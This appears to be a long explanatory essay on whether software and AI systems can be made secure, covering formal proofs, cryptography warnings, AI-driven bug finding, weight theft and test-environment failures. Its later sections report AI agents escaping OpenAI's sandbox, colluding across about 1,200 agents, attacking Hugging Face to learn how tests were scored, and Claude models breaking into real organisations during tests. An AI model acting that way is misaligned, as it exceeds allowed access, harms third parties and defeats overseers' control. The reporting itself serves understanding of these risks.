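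The optimists are right that small components that do one fixed job can be "unhackable", if the word means proven secure within a formal model. To extend the claim to a household robot, someone would have to specify everything the robot, its app, its cloud service and its support desk should do, and nobody has done so.

### Failures at the edge of a proof

The electronic lock could fail even with a flawless proof. Suppose its program stops comparing as soon as it finds a wrong digit. A guess with the right first digit then takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who can measure the difference can find the code one digit at a time. He needs at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000. The proof is correct, but the specification didn't cover time. Engineers call this kind of leak a timing channel.

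Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploited a timing channel in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. For example, a program may check that a requested position lies within a table of 16 entries before it reads the entry. An attacker requests position 5,000, which holds a secret byte. The processor predicts that the check will pass, reads the byte, and uses its value to choose which of 256 places in memory to load next. When the prediction proves wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded from the chosen place stays in its cache, a small store of recently used data. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest read reveals the byte.

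The widespread assumption that discarded work leaves no trace was wrong. The seL4 team had excluded timing channels from its confidentiality proof, so the theorem remained true. But if a customer had bought the kernel to keep one program's secrets from another, those secrets could still have leaked through a timing channel.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers have to agree on the same data. Some of the bugs could crash a server or give customers wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network, the disk or the user. The proofs relied on the assumption that this code worked. In one system, it didn't separate text from commands properly, so a customer could hide extra commands in a request, much as Unitree's robots accepted a command in place of a Wi-Fi password.

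Three more bugs were in the specifications. The last two were in the tools that checked the proofs, and one of them could make a tool approve an incorrect program, which is the closest any of these cases comes to a failed proof. The researchers found no mistakes in the parts the proofs covered. They also noted that the bugs clustered at the boundary between verified and unverified code, so testers can focus there.

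In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, a successful attack on a Wi-Fi procedure that other researchers had proved secure twelve years earlier. In this procedure, a phone and a router exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. After the third message, the phone installs the key and starts numbering its packets so that each one is encrypted differently. If the router doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third one again. Many phones then reinstalled the key and restarted the numbering. An attacker within radio range could force this by blocking the fourth message.

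Two packets with the same key and number have the same mask, a string of bits that the phone combines with the text. If P₁ and P₂ are the two texts and M is the mask, the attacker sees P₁ ⊕ M and P₂ ⊕ M, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining the two cancels the mask and leaves P₁ ⊕ P₂, so if he can guess one text, he can read the other. He never learns the key, and the researchers had correctly proved that the key stays secret. But their model left out the moment when a phone installs the key, and the assumption that this moment didn't matter was false.

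### Encryption, the strongest case

Cryptographers have the best claim to have made something unhackable. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that one method, the one-time pad, reveals nothing about a message except its length, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length that is never reused, so every possible message of that length is equally consistent with what the attacker sees. But both parties need to share a key as long as everything they will ever send. If they use any of it twice, an attacker can combine the two encrypted messages to cancel out the key, as in KRACK.

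Everyday encryption uses short keys and offers protection in the economic sense. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and an attacker who tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The danger is that someone finds a faster method than trying every key. Many proofs in cryptography show that anyone who broke a scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem quickly. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but mathematicians believe they are because decades of attempts have failed, which is the kind of evidence Herley warned about.

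RSA, a method that secures many websites and software updates, would fail if someone could quickly find the prime factors of very large numbers. In theory, a large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could do that. NIST therefore published standards in 2024 for "post-quantum" algorithms, which rely on different mathematical problems.

### The warnings of 2 December 2026

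On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed new weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They reached this view together with the companies, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. They still called for faster upgrades, because they expect criminals and hostile states to get similar AI capabilities.

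The NSA also issued a stronger warning to a narrower audience. It told operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the agency as describing a threat from recent discoveries by AI firms "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) gives the impression that the discoveries alone amount to such a threat.

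The two warnings are compatible, because a weakness could be grave for a few systems, or could affect many systems but take years to become usable. The NSA's technical guidance doesn't show which is the case. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA tells operators to remove several unapproved methods, some of which secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but doesn't claim that anyone has broken them. The agency even suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded.

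The agencies haven't disclosed which algorithms are affected, how the attacks work, how much faster they are than older ones, or whether they need a quantum computer. A US official declined to name the companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that the Financial Times attributed the warning to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research in this area. Neither the NSA nor the companies have publicly confirmed or denied the request.

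Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice within hours. This shows that they support the upgrade, which several of them already favoured, but not what they know. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal".

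Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Keenan Skelly, the head of Divergent Labs, wrote that "nobody broke RSA", according to gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. She may well be right, but outsiders can't rule out a secret discovery. The public evidence indicates that people with access to the findings think they justify faster upgrades, but it doesn't show that anyone has broken a widely used algorithm.

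Delaying the upgrade is risky even if no attack works yet, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a test for this. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the upgrade takes *y* years, and a working attack arrives in *z* years, the owner is too late when *x* + *y* > *z*. A hospital that must protect its records for 25 years and needs five years to upgrade is too late if an attack arrives in less than 30.

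Many robots and other long-lived machines check the signature on each software update with an algorithm built into their hardware at the factory. If that algorithm fails, an attacker can sign a false update, and the maker can't fix the check with a genuine update. gHale reports that the NSA warned such equipment may need replacing, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that operators should isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately. The replacement will take years. Otto writes that an executive order in 2026 moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

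### Anthropic's published result

Two days before the warnings, Anthropic published four papers on cryptography, and many readers assumed that the agencies were responding to them. Otto links the papers to the warnings, while Matishak and Martin call the connection unclear. But the US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. The guidance supports his account. Anthropic's result weakens the theory behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards, but the NSA is telling operators to adopt those standards.

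An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude model found the result, a method for attacking both standards with a quantum computer. It beats older methods only with keys much larger than anyone uses. A panel of outside cryptographers estimated that attacking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). For scale, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The panel found no new attack for ordinary computers.

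The panel expects researchers to improve the method, but nobody knows whether the improvements could ever make it practical. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in the "structured" mathematical problems behind both standards. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains that the other three papers support the security of less structured versions. The panel advised organisations to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't defeat them all. Martin reports that much internet traffic already pairs ML-KEM with an older algorithm.

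The papers' own proofs have the same weak point as seL4's. Anthropic published versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the formal statements, but someone still has to confirm that those statements mean the same as the papers' claims. By Anthropic's account, only AI models had done so when it published the Lean versions.

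### Why nobody can fully specify a neural network

Language models and most robot vision systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training. Engineers can't prove such a network secure the way they proved seL4 correct, because they have no full specification of what the network should do.

A specification for sorting a list only has to say that the output contains the same items in ascending order. A specification for recognising a child on the stairs would have to define which of all possible camera images show a child. Engineers can't write that definition, so they train a network on examples instead of programming the rule directly.

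Narrower properties are easier to state. For a particular image *x*, a researcher can try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image *x*′ that satisfies ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no pixel has changed by more than ε. A successful proof rules out attacks that slightly alter that one image, but it doesn't cover a sticker on the wall, which changes a few pixels a lot, or the next image from the camera.

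Even these proofs become difficult as networks grow. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of small networks designed to keep aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 units that either pass a number on or output zero, so in the worst case a checker would have to examine 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their method avoided most of them, but a modern language model is vastly larger.

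For an AI agent that reads email, a bigger obstacle than size is that no formula over the words of an email separates the requests the agent's owner would approve from the rest. Engineers could prove that the computer performs all of the model's arithmetic correctly, but that wouldn't protect the owner from a stranger's hidden instruction, because a model that obeys one also does its arithmetic correctly. They can, however, specify the ordinary software around the model, as CaMeL does with its rules about where information may go.

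## Whether AI that finds flaws will let defenders catch up

Engineers can prove a small kernel correct, but the makers of larger programs mostly have to find flaws and fix them one at a time. AI models have become so good at finding flaws that some engineers now expect defenders to win. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, made this argument in *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026.

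A program contains a finite number of flaws. Automated tools have long found some, but finding others required a skilled person to read the code, which is slow and expensive. This favoured attackers, who could spend months looking for a single flaw while the maker had to find them all. If an AI model can cheaply find everything a skilled person can, attackers lose that advantage. The maker also has the code first, so it can search each version before release. Mozilla concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

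Each version of a program has a finite number of flaws, but companies keep changing their programs, and each change can add more. The argument also covers only flaws that a programmer can remove, which excludes prompt injection.

### What Mythos Preview found in Firefox

Mozilla's optimism comes from its work with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company's partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in June.

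*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla ran many copies of the model at once, told each one that a particular file contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and build a test that triggered it. Running the tests filtered out most false reports, which had made Mozilla's earlier experiments with AI impractical. Engineers then removed duplicates, judged how serious each flaw was and wrote the fixes.

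Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The flaws it has described publicly include one that was 15 years old and another that was 20.

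A flaw rated high-severity may not be usable in an attack. Mozilla assigns the rating when it sees signs such as a program using memory it has already released, and doesn't usually build an exploit to check. Firefox also runs websites in sandboxes, so an attacker generally has to combine several flaws to take over the computer. The models often tried to escape the sandbox through a route that Mozilla had closed years earlier by changing the browser's design. Those attempts failed because the change had blocked a whole family of attacks, without anyone having to find each flaw.

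Mozilla says it has found no kind of flaw that people can discover but Mythos Preview can't. This is hard to check, because nobody knows which flaws remain. The 271 flaws found would be nearly all of them if Firefox had 300, but less than 1% if it had 30,000. Mozilla acknowledges it hasn't found them all.

### Testing the search on flaws that people already knew about

Researchers can estimate what a search misses by trying it on old code whose flaws are already known. Anthropic did this for logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow but often keeps running normally. The imaginary home robot's server had such a bug when it showed video to any customer who had logged in. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual input until it crashes, would miss this bug because the server keeps running. Finding it requires working out that only the robot's owner should see the video.

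Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, compared four methods. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the design and results. The researchers chose 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026 in four programs, including the database SQLite. They gave the model the old code but not the fix, and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. A bug counted as found if an input gave different results in the old and fixed versions.

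Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, found 11 of the 21 bugs when it read the code and tested its own ideas. It found eight when it tried to argue informally that the code was correct and looked for places where the argument failed. Fuzzing and a second automated technique found none, even with the model's help. When the researchers told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow, the two successful methods found 20 and 21 bugs.

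The hard part is therefore working out what the program is meant to do. This could favour makers, who can write down their own rules, while attackers have to infer them. But the researchers supplied the exact rule that each bug broke, whereas a maker would have to list every rule that might matter. Outsiders can also get the rules wrong. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes an earlier experiment by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in which an AI agent reported that a calendar program sometimes put Easter on a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the program was using a different calendar.

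Newer models found more bugs without hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the newest models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing the code. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled, while Opus 4.5 found one and Sonnet 4.5 found none. Mythos 5.2's success rate on those nine was about 56%, compared with 71% on all 21. The improvement seems real, but nine bugs are too few to measure it precisely.

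The benchmark may also overstate how thorough the search is, because it contains only bugs that somebody had already found. Bugs that everyone has missed could be harder to find. But the same runs found 316 bugs outside the original set, 127 of which appeared to be new. Another language model checked these findings, so human reviewers may still reject some of them.

In separate searches of current software, Anthropic's model found flaws in components that protect other programs. One flaw, in Caliptra, which checks a chip's firmware, could have let the chip run unverified firmware. Another let an ordinary Mac user gain root access. The model also reported more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that decides whether certain programs can safely run inside the kernel. Apple and Caliptra's developers fixed the flaws in their products before Anthropic published the study.

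### When the number of flaws stops falling

Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, and each month its maker finds and fixes 20% of those that remain. After a year, 1,000 × 0.8¹², or about 69, are left. After two years, about five are left, which is the kind of outcome Mozilla hopes for.

Now suppose that new code adds 50 flaws a month. The number still falls at first, but it settles near 250, where the maker fixes 20%, or 50 flaws, each month and adds just as many. If *a* is the number added each month and *r* is the share fixed each month, the total settles at *a*/*r*. The starting number affects only how long this takes, so a program with 10,000 flaws would reach the same level later.

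The total number of flaws depends on how quickly the maker adds them and what share it can fix. If AI doubles that share to 40%, the total settles at 125. But if programmers also use AI to write twice as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, the total returns to 250. Mozilla warns in a footnote that code written with AI could become too complex for people to understand, and that its flaws could get harder to find as quickly as the search for them improves.

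Searching code before release reduces the number of new flaws that reach customers. If the maker catches 80% of new flaws before release, only 10 a month get through and the total settles near 50. To reach 50 by repairing released code alone, the maker would have to fix every flaw within a month. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as programmers submit it, which would probably help more in the long run than fixing old flaws faster. Proofs could also help by ruling out some kinds of flaw in advance. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of freely available code that other programs use.

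The example's assumption that the maker can always fix 20% of the flaws is generous, since that means 200 repairs in the first month. If a team can't fix flaws as fast as its new code adds them, it falls further behind no matter how many its AI finds, like the robot app's team in the earlier example.

### Fixing flaws still takes people

The evidence so far suggests that repairs are the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch them.

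Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteer maintainers. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The number was low partly because the reports were recent, but some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the flaws that are taking longest to fix.

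The number of findings then grew much faster than the number of recorded fixes. Garrity counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026), and 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by 2 November (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, VulnCheck, 2026). He calls this "a staggering failure".

But dividing 217 by 37,966 is unfair to the maintainers, because most of the findings had never reached them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 findings and that Anthropic's ledger marked 5,087 as disclosed. The ledger may also miss some patches. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for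 5,087 vulnerabilities, or about 12%, which is much higher than Garrity's figure but still low.

Checking reports also takes work. Outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, but Anthropic's newer scanning service leaves the checking to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through the project, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, while VulnCheck says the other nine were still awaiting a decision. Results from cURL alone can't show how accurate the service is in general, and people had already searched its code thoroughly.

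Money and staff don't completely solve the problem. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that Microsoft struggled to fix flaws as fast as Mythos Preview found them. According to the extract in Techdirt's *bug hunting*, a slide at an internal meeting in May listed 90 critical and 141 important bugs that the model had found in April in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. Mozilla kept up in April, but more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

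Companies do seem to fix flaws faster in their own code, where they don't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report first. Anthropic says that its customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### Patches that nobody installs

Customers still have to install each patch, and until they do, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to narrow the search for the flaw to a few lines. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) quotes an estimate from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, that organisations take 55 days on average to install a patch. Verizon found a somewhat shorter median time for flaws that attackers were already using.

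Attackers can be much quicker. Among the exploited flaws in Mayoral-Vilches's dataset, the median time from disclosure to exploitation was already zero days in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. However, VulnCheck has linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and knows of attacks on only two. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed the useful ones in time.

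The number of patches is rising too. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expects its releases to keep growing for some time. If a software maker publishes 25 patches a month and a customer installs each one 55 days later, about 45 publicly known flaws are open on the customer's machine at any time. At 400 patches a month, the number is about 730. The maker's code is getting safer, but attackers have more known flaws to choose from until the customer installs updates faster.

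Researchers who find a flaw in software normally give its maker time to write a patch before they publish the flaw. Anthropic will cut that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws that it reports from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic argues that if one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping the flaw secret protects people for less time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will also move to 30 days in January 2028. Shorter deadlines push makers to work faster, but they leave customers exposed if a flaw is published before its maker can patch it.

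Old devices are in the worst position. Suppose 30% of a company's robots never install another update. The company may reduce the flaws in its current software from 1,000 to 69, but those robots still have all 1,000, and attackers can use the patches to find many of them. Robot makers also seem to have a weaker record of fixing flaws, judging by the Robotic Hacking Community's database.

### What attackers could do with the same models

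The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated attack on a company network to measure what a model could do for an attacker. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. If each version had a 45% chance of success per attempt, there would still be about a 13% chance of the later one succeeding at least three more times than the earlier one. The later version was also the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. A real company's staff might notice the attack and stop it, so these results don't show how likely a real break-in is.

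Later tests involved real products. In October 2026 Anthropic said that an unreleased model had built working exploits for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, according to Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*. For Chrome, the model combined four flaws so that opening a webpage was enough to start a program outside the browser's sandbox. Layers of protection are supposed to force attackers to find several flaws that work together, which the model did. Anthropic says fixes are available, but there is no sign that anyone has independently repeated the tests.

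Outside researchers have used Mythos Preview for similar work. Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI* reports that the research team Calif used the model to help gain root access to a new Mac. The exploit bypassed a hardware protection Apple designed to stop the most common memory attacks. Calif told Apple about the exploit before announcing the result.

Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, but other companies soon built capable models. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team says GLM-5.3 is also strong at building exploits, and that its developer released it without meaningful safeguards against misuse. Attackers are also building their own tools. In November, Google's threat researchers reported finding an exposed server with a system for researching vulnerabilities and weaponizing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

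### Lasting advantage or dangerous transition

Mozilla is the most optimistic, arguing that defenders can now find nearly every flaw and gain a lasting advantage. Anthropic expects important software to become much safer eventually, but warns of a risky period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Xu Zou of Palo Alto Networks stresses the danger, writing that "the patch window has collapsed". Garrity doubts that Anthropic's findings are as dangerous as the company suggested. Stenberg had earlier called the excitement over Mythos mainly marketing, according to Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic*.

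Several of them have something to gain, since Anthropic sells the models, and Palo Alto Networks and VulnCheck sell security products. Mozilla has less reason to exaggerate, but Firefox is an unusually favourable case. Mozilla controls the code, could call on over 100 contributors, and can send updates straight to its users. A volunteer who maintains a library alone, or a company with robots in thousands of cupboards, lacks those advantages, so the dangerous period could last years longer for them than for Firefox.

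Mozilla's records could show whether Firefox's flaws are running out. In the invented example, the maker fixes 200 flaws in the first month. If it adds no new ones, the monthly number falls to about 17 by the end of the year, but if new code keeps adding 50 a month, it levels off near 50. Firefox's 423 fixes in April are consistent with either course. A falling monthly number would support Mozilla's optimism if Mozilla kept searching just as hard. But each improved model could raise the number again by finding flaws that the previous one missed.

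## Whether companies are betting that their systems will not be compromised

A company is betting that a system will not be compromised if a compromise would make the outcome of its plan unacceptable and it has no adequate fallback. This is true whatever its planners believe about the system's security. A motorist who drives without insurance and couldn't pay for the damage from a crash is betting that she won't crash, even if she knows that cars do. Similarly, a manufacturer that puts the same secret key in every robot and has no way to replace it is betting that nobody will obtain the key.

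A fallback that works by stopping an intruder is adequate only if the company notices the break-in and stops the intruder before the first harm it can't accept. Suppose an intruder needs six hours to get from a hospital's website to its patient records. If the staff notice within an hour and disconnect the server an hour later, the records are safe. If they notice after a week, they can only prevent the next theft. Backups and insurance are different, because they make the harm easier to bear instead of preventing it.

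Advertising is poor evidence of whether companies are betting that their systems will not be compromised. Sellers have occasionally called a product unhackable, as the makers of Bitfi, a device for storing cryptocurrency, did in 2018 before researchers broke into it. OpenAI has been more cautious, saying that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. In its technical report on a 2026 break-in by its own models, OpenAI wrote in a heading that the tests took place "in a secure environment", even though the models had escaped from it. But it also concluded in the report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". A company can believe that and still run a project that goes badly wrong if one control fails, so its plans are better evidence.

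### Stolen model weights

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, without the filters, monitoring and account bans that the company applies on its own servers. The company can't patch the copy, and the thief can retrain it. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model, and Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, says his group removed the model's safety training for a few hundred dollars.

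The usual scale for this problem has five security levels and comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) summarises each level by the attackers it should withstand.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals making random attempts |
| 2 | Opportunistic criminals, such as those who use ransomware or mass phishing |
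| 3 | Fairly well-resourced groups that don't work for a state |
| 4 | Moderately resourced state attacks, or a top state with more important targets |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the company is a priority |

Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most AI laboratories were between levels 2 and 3. He thinks they need level 5, because the most capable states can break into almost any target and will want the best AI models. According to Ladish, RAND suggested that the necessary research could take five years. His own rough guess was that level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid this would fall behind rivals that didn't, so he expects commercial incentives to take companies only to level 3, or perhaps 4. He thinks governments will have to help with the rest.

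Ladish's claim about what states can do is well supported. He says Chinese attackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure suppliers first, even though the US government had strong reasons to protect the designs. His estimate of the laboratories' security is less well supported, because it is an outsider's guess from almost three years ago. He acknowledged that Anthropic's security team had already grown from two part-time staff in 2022 to a few dozen people.

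More recent evidence is indirect. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 internal files and then published the source code of its coding tool. Neither leak included weights, which a company may guard much more closely than its other files. But a company can't fully protect copies of a model that it has lost track of. OpenAI had locked down the weights of a family of misbehaving research models by 23 July 2026, but six days later it found another saved version from that family and shut it down too.

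The companies have not publicly committed to RAND's security level 5. When Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended security in line with RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model could do. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was further controlling access to its model weights, but it did not name a RAND level or the attackers it had in mind.

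A company that leaves a state out of its threat model may expect the state not to try, or may consider the defence too expensive, so the omission doesn't imply that the company thinks an attack would fail. Whether the company is betting that its systems won't be compromised depends on which consequences of a compromise are considered. Anthropic or OpenAI could probably survive the theft of a model's weights as a business, since most customers would still prefer a supported service to a stolen model. But if a company relies on filters on its servers to stop people from using a model to develop weapons, a thief with the weights can run the model without those filters, and the company has no obvious fallback.

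The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky made a broader version of this argument in an interview collected in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He said that almost every story in which the future goes well requires that nobody evil steals the weights. But he argued that imperfect security is still useful, because better protection can force a state to spend more, take longer and risk getting caught, and a few months could matter a great deal. His interviewer objected that even a billion dollars would be a small sum for a large state. Karnofsky replied that attackers often fail at difficult operations, and that a state might hold back if it risked being caught.

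Delaying a theft is useful if the danger comes from having the best model. If a theft takes nine months and the company produces a much better model every six, the thief is always behind. But a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after a better one appears. A theft may also go unnoticed for a very long time. Ladish says victims never notice most state attacks, which he infers from comparing leaked lists of American targets with the break-ins that became public. Even a company that noticed a theft at once couldn't get the copy back.

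### OpenAI's test environment

Before releasing a model, AI laboratories test how well it can hack. They give it a target inside a sandbox and switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so they can measure everything the model can do. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A laboratory that runs such a test is betting on the containment unless something else would stop an escaped model in time.

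According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in a training run had reached the internet without permission by 26 May 2026, and an internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI then found that the agents had taken control of that service. The company blocked the routes it had identified and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

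The next day, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They ran programs on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and its staff didn't connect it to the break-in until the following day.

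METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

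The review was limited to six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and a contractor, who relied heavily on AI to analyse the records. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the report. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. METR therefore provides independent evidence of what the agents did, but the account of how OpenAI noticed and responded comes from OpenAI.

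OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had concentrated it on training and internal use of its models, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI wasn't running it on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying these events.

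Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI nearly agreed in its public post, which said that some early signals *should* have led to an earlier response, but its technical report said only that they *could* have.

OpenAI can reply that it had tested the environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of carelessness over the first escape, but OpenAI could have been careful and still have bet that the environment would hold. By 7 July, it knew that agents had defeated some of its controls. It repaired the weaknesses it had found, then restarted the tests without the monitoring that might have caught a second escape. It was still relying on the environment to contain the agents, even though the environment had recently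 failed.

### The same failure elsewhere

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Nobody was watching the tests in real time, and Anthropic found the cases on 24 July, the day after it began its review. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had left the connection open.

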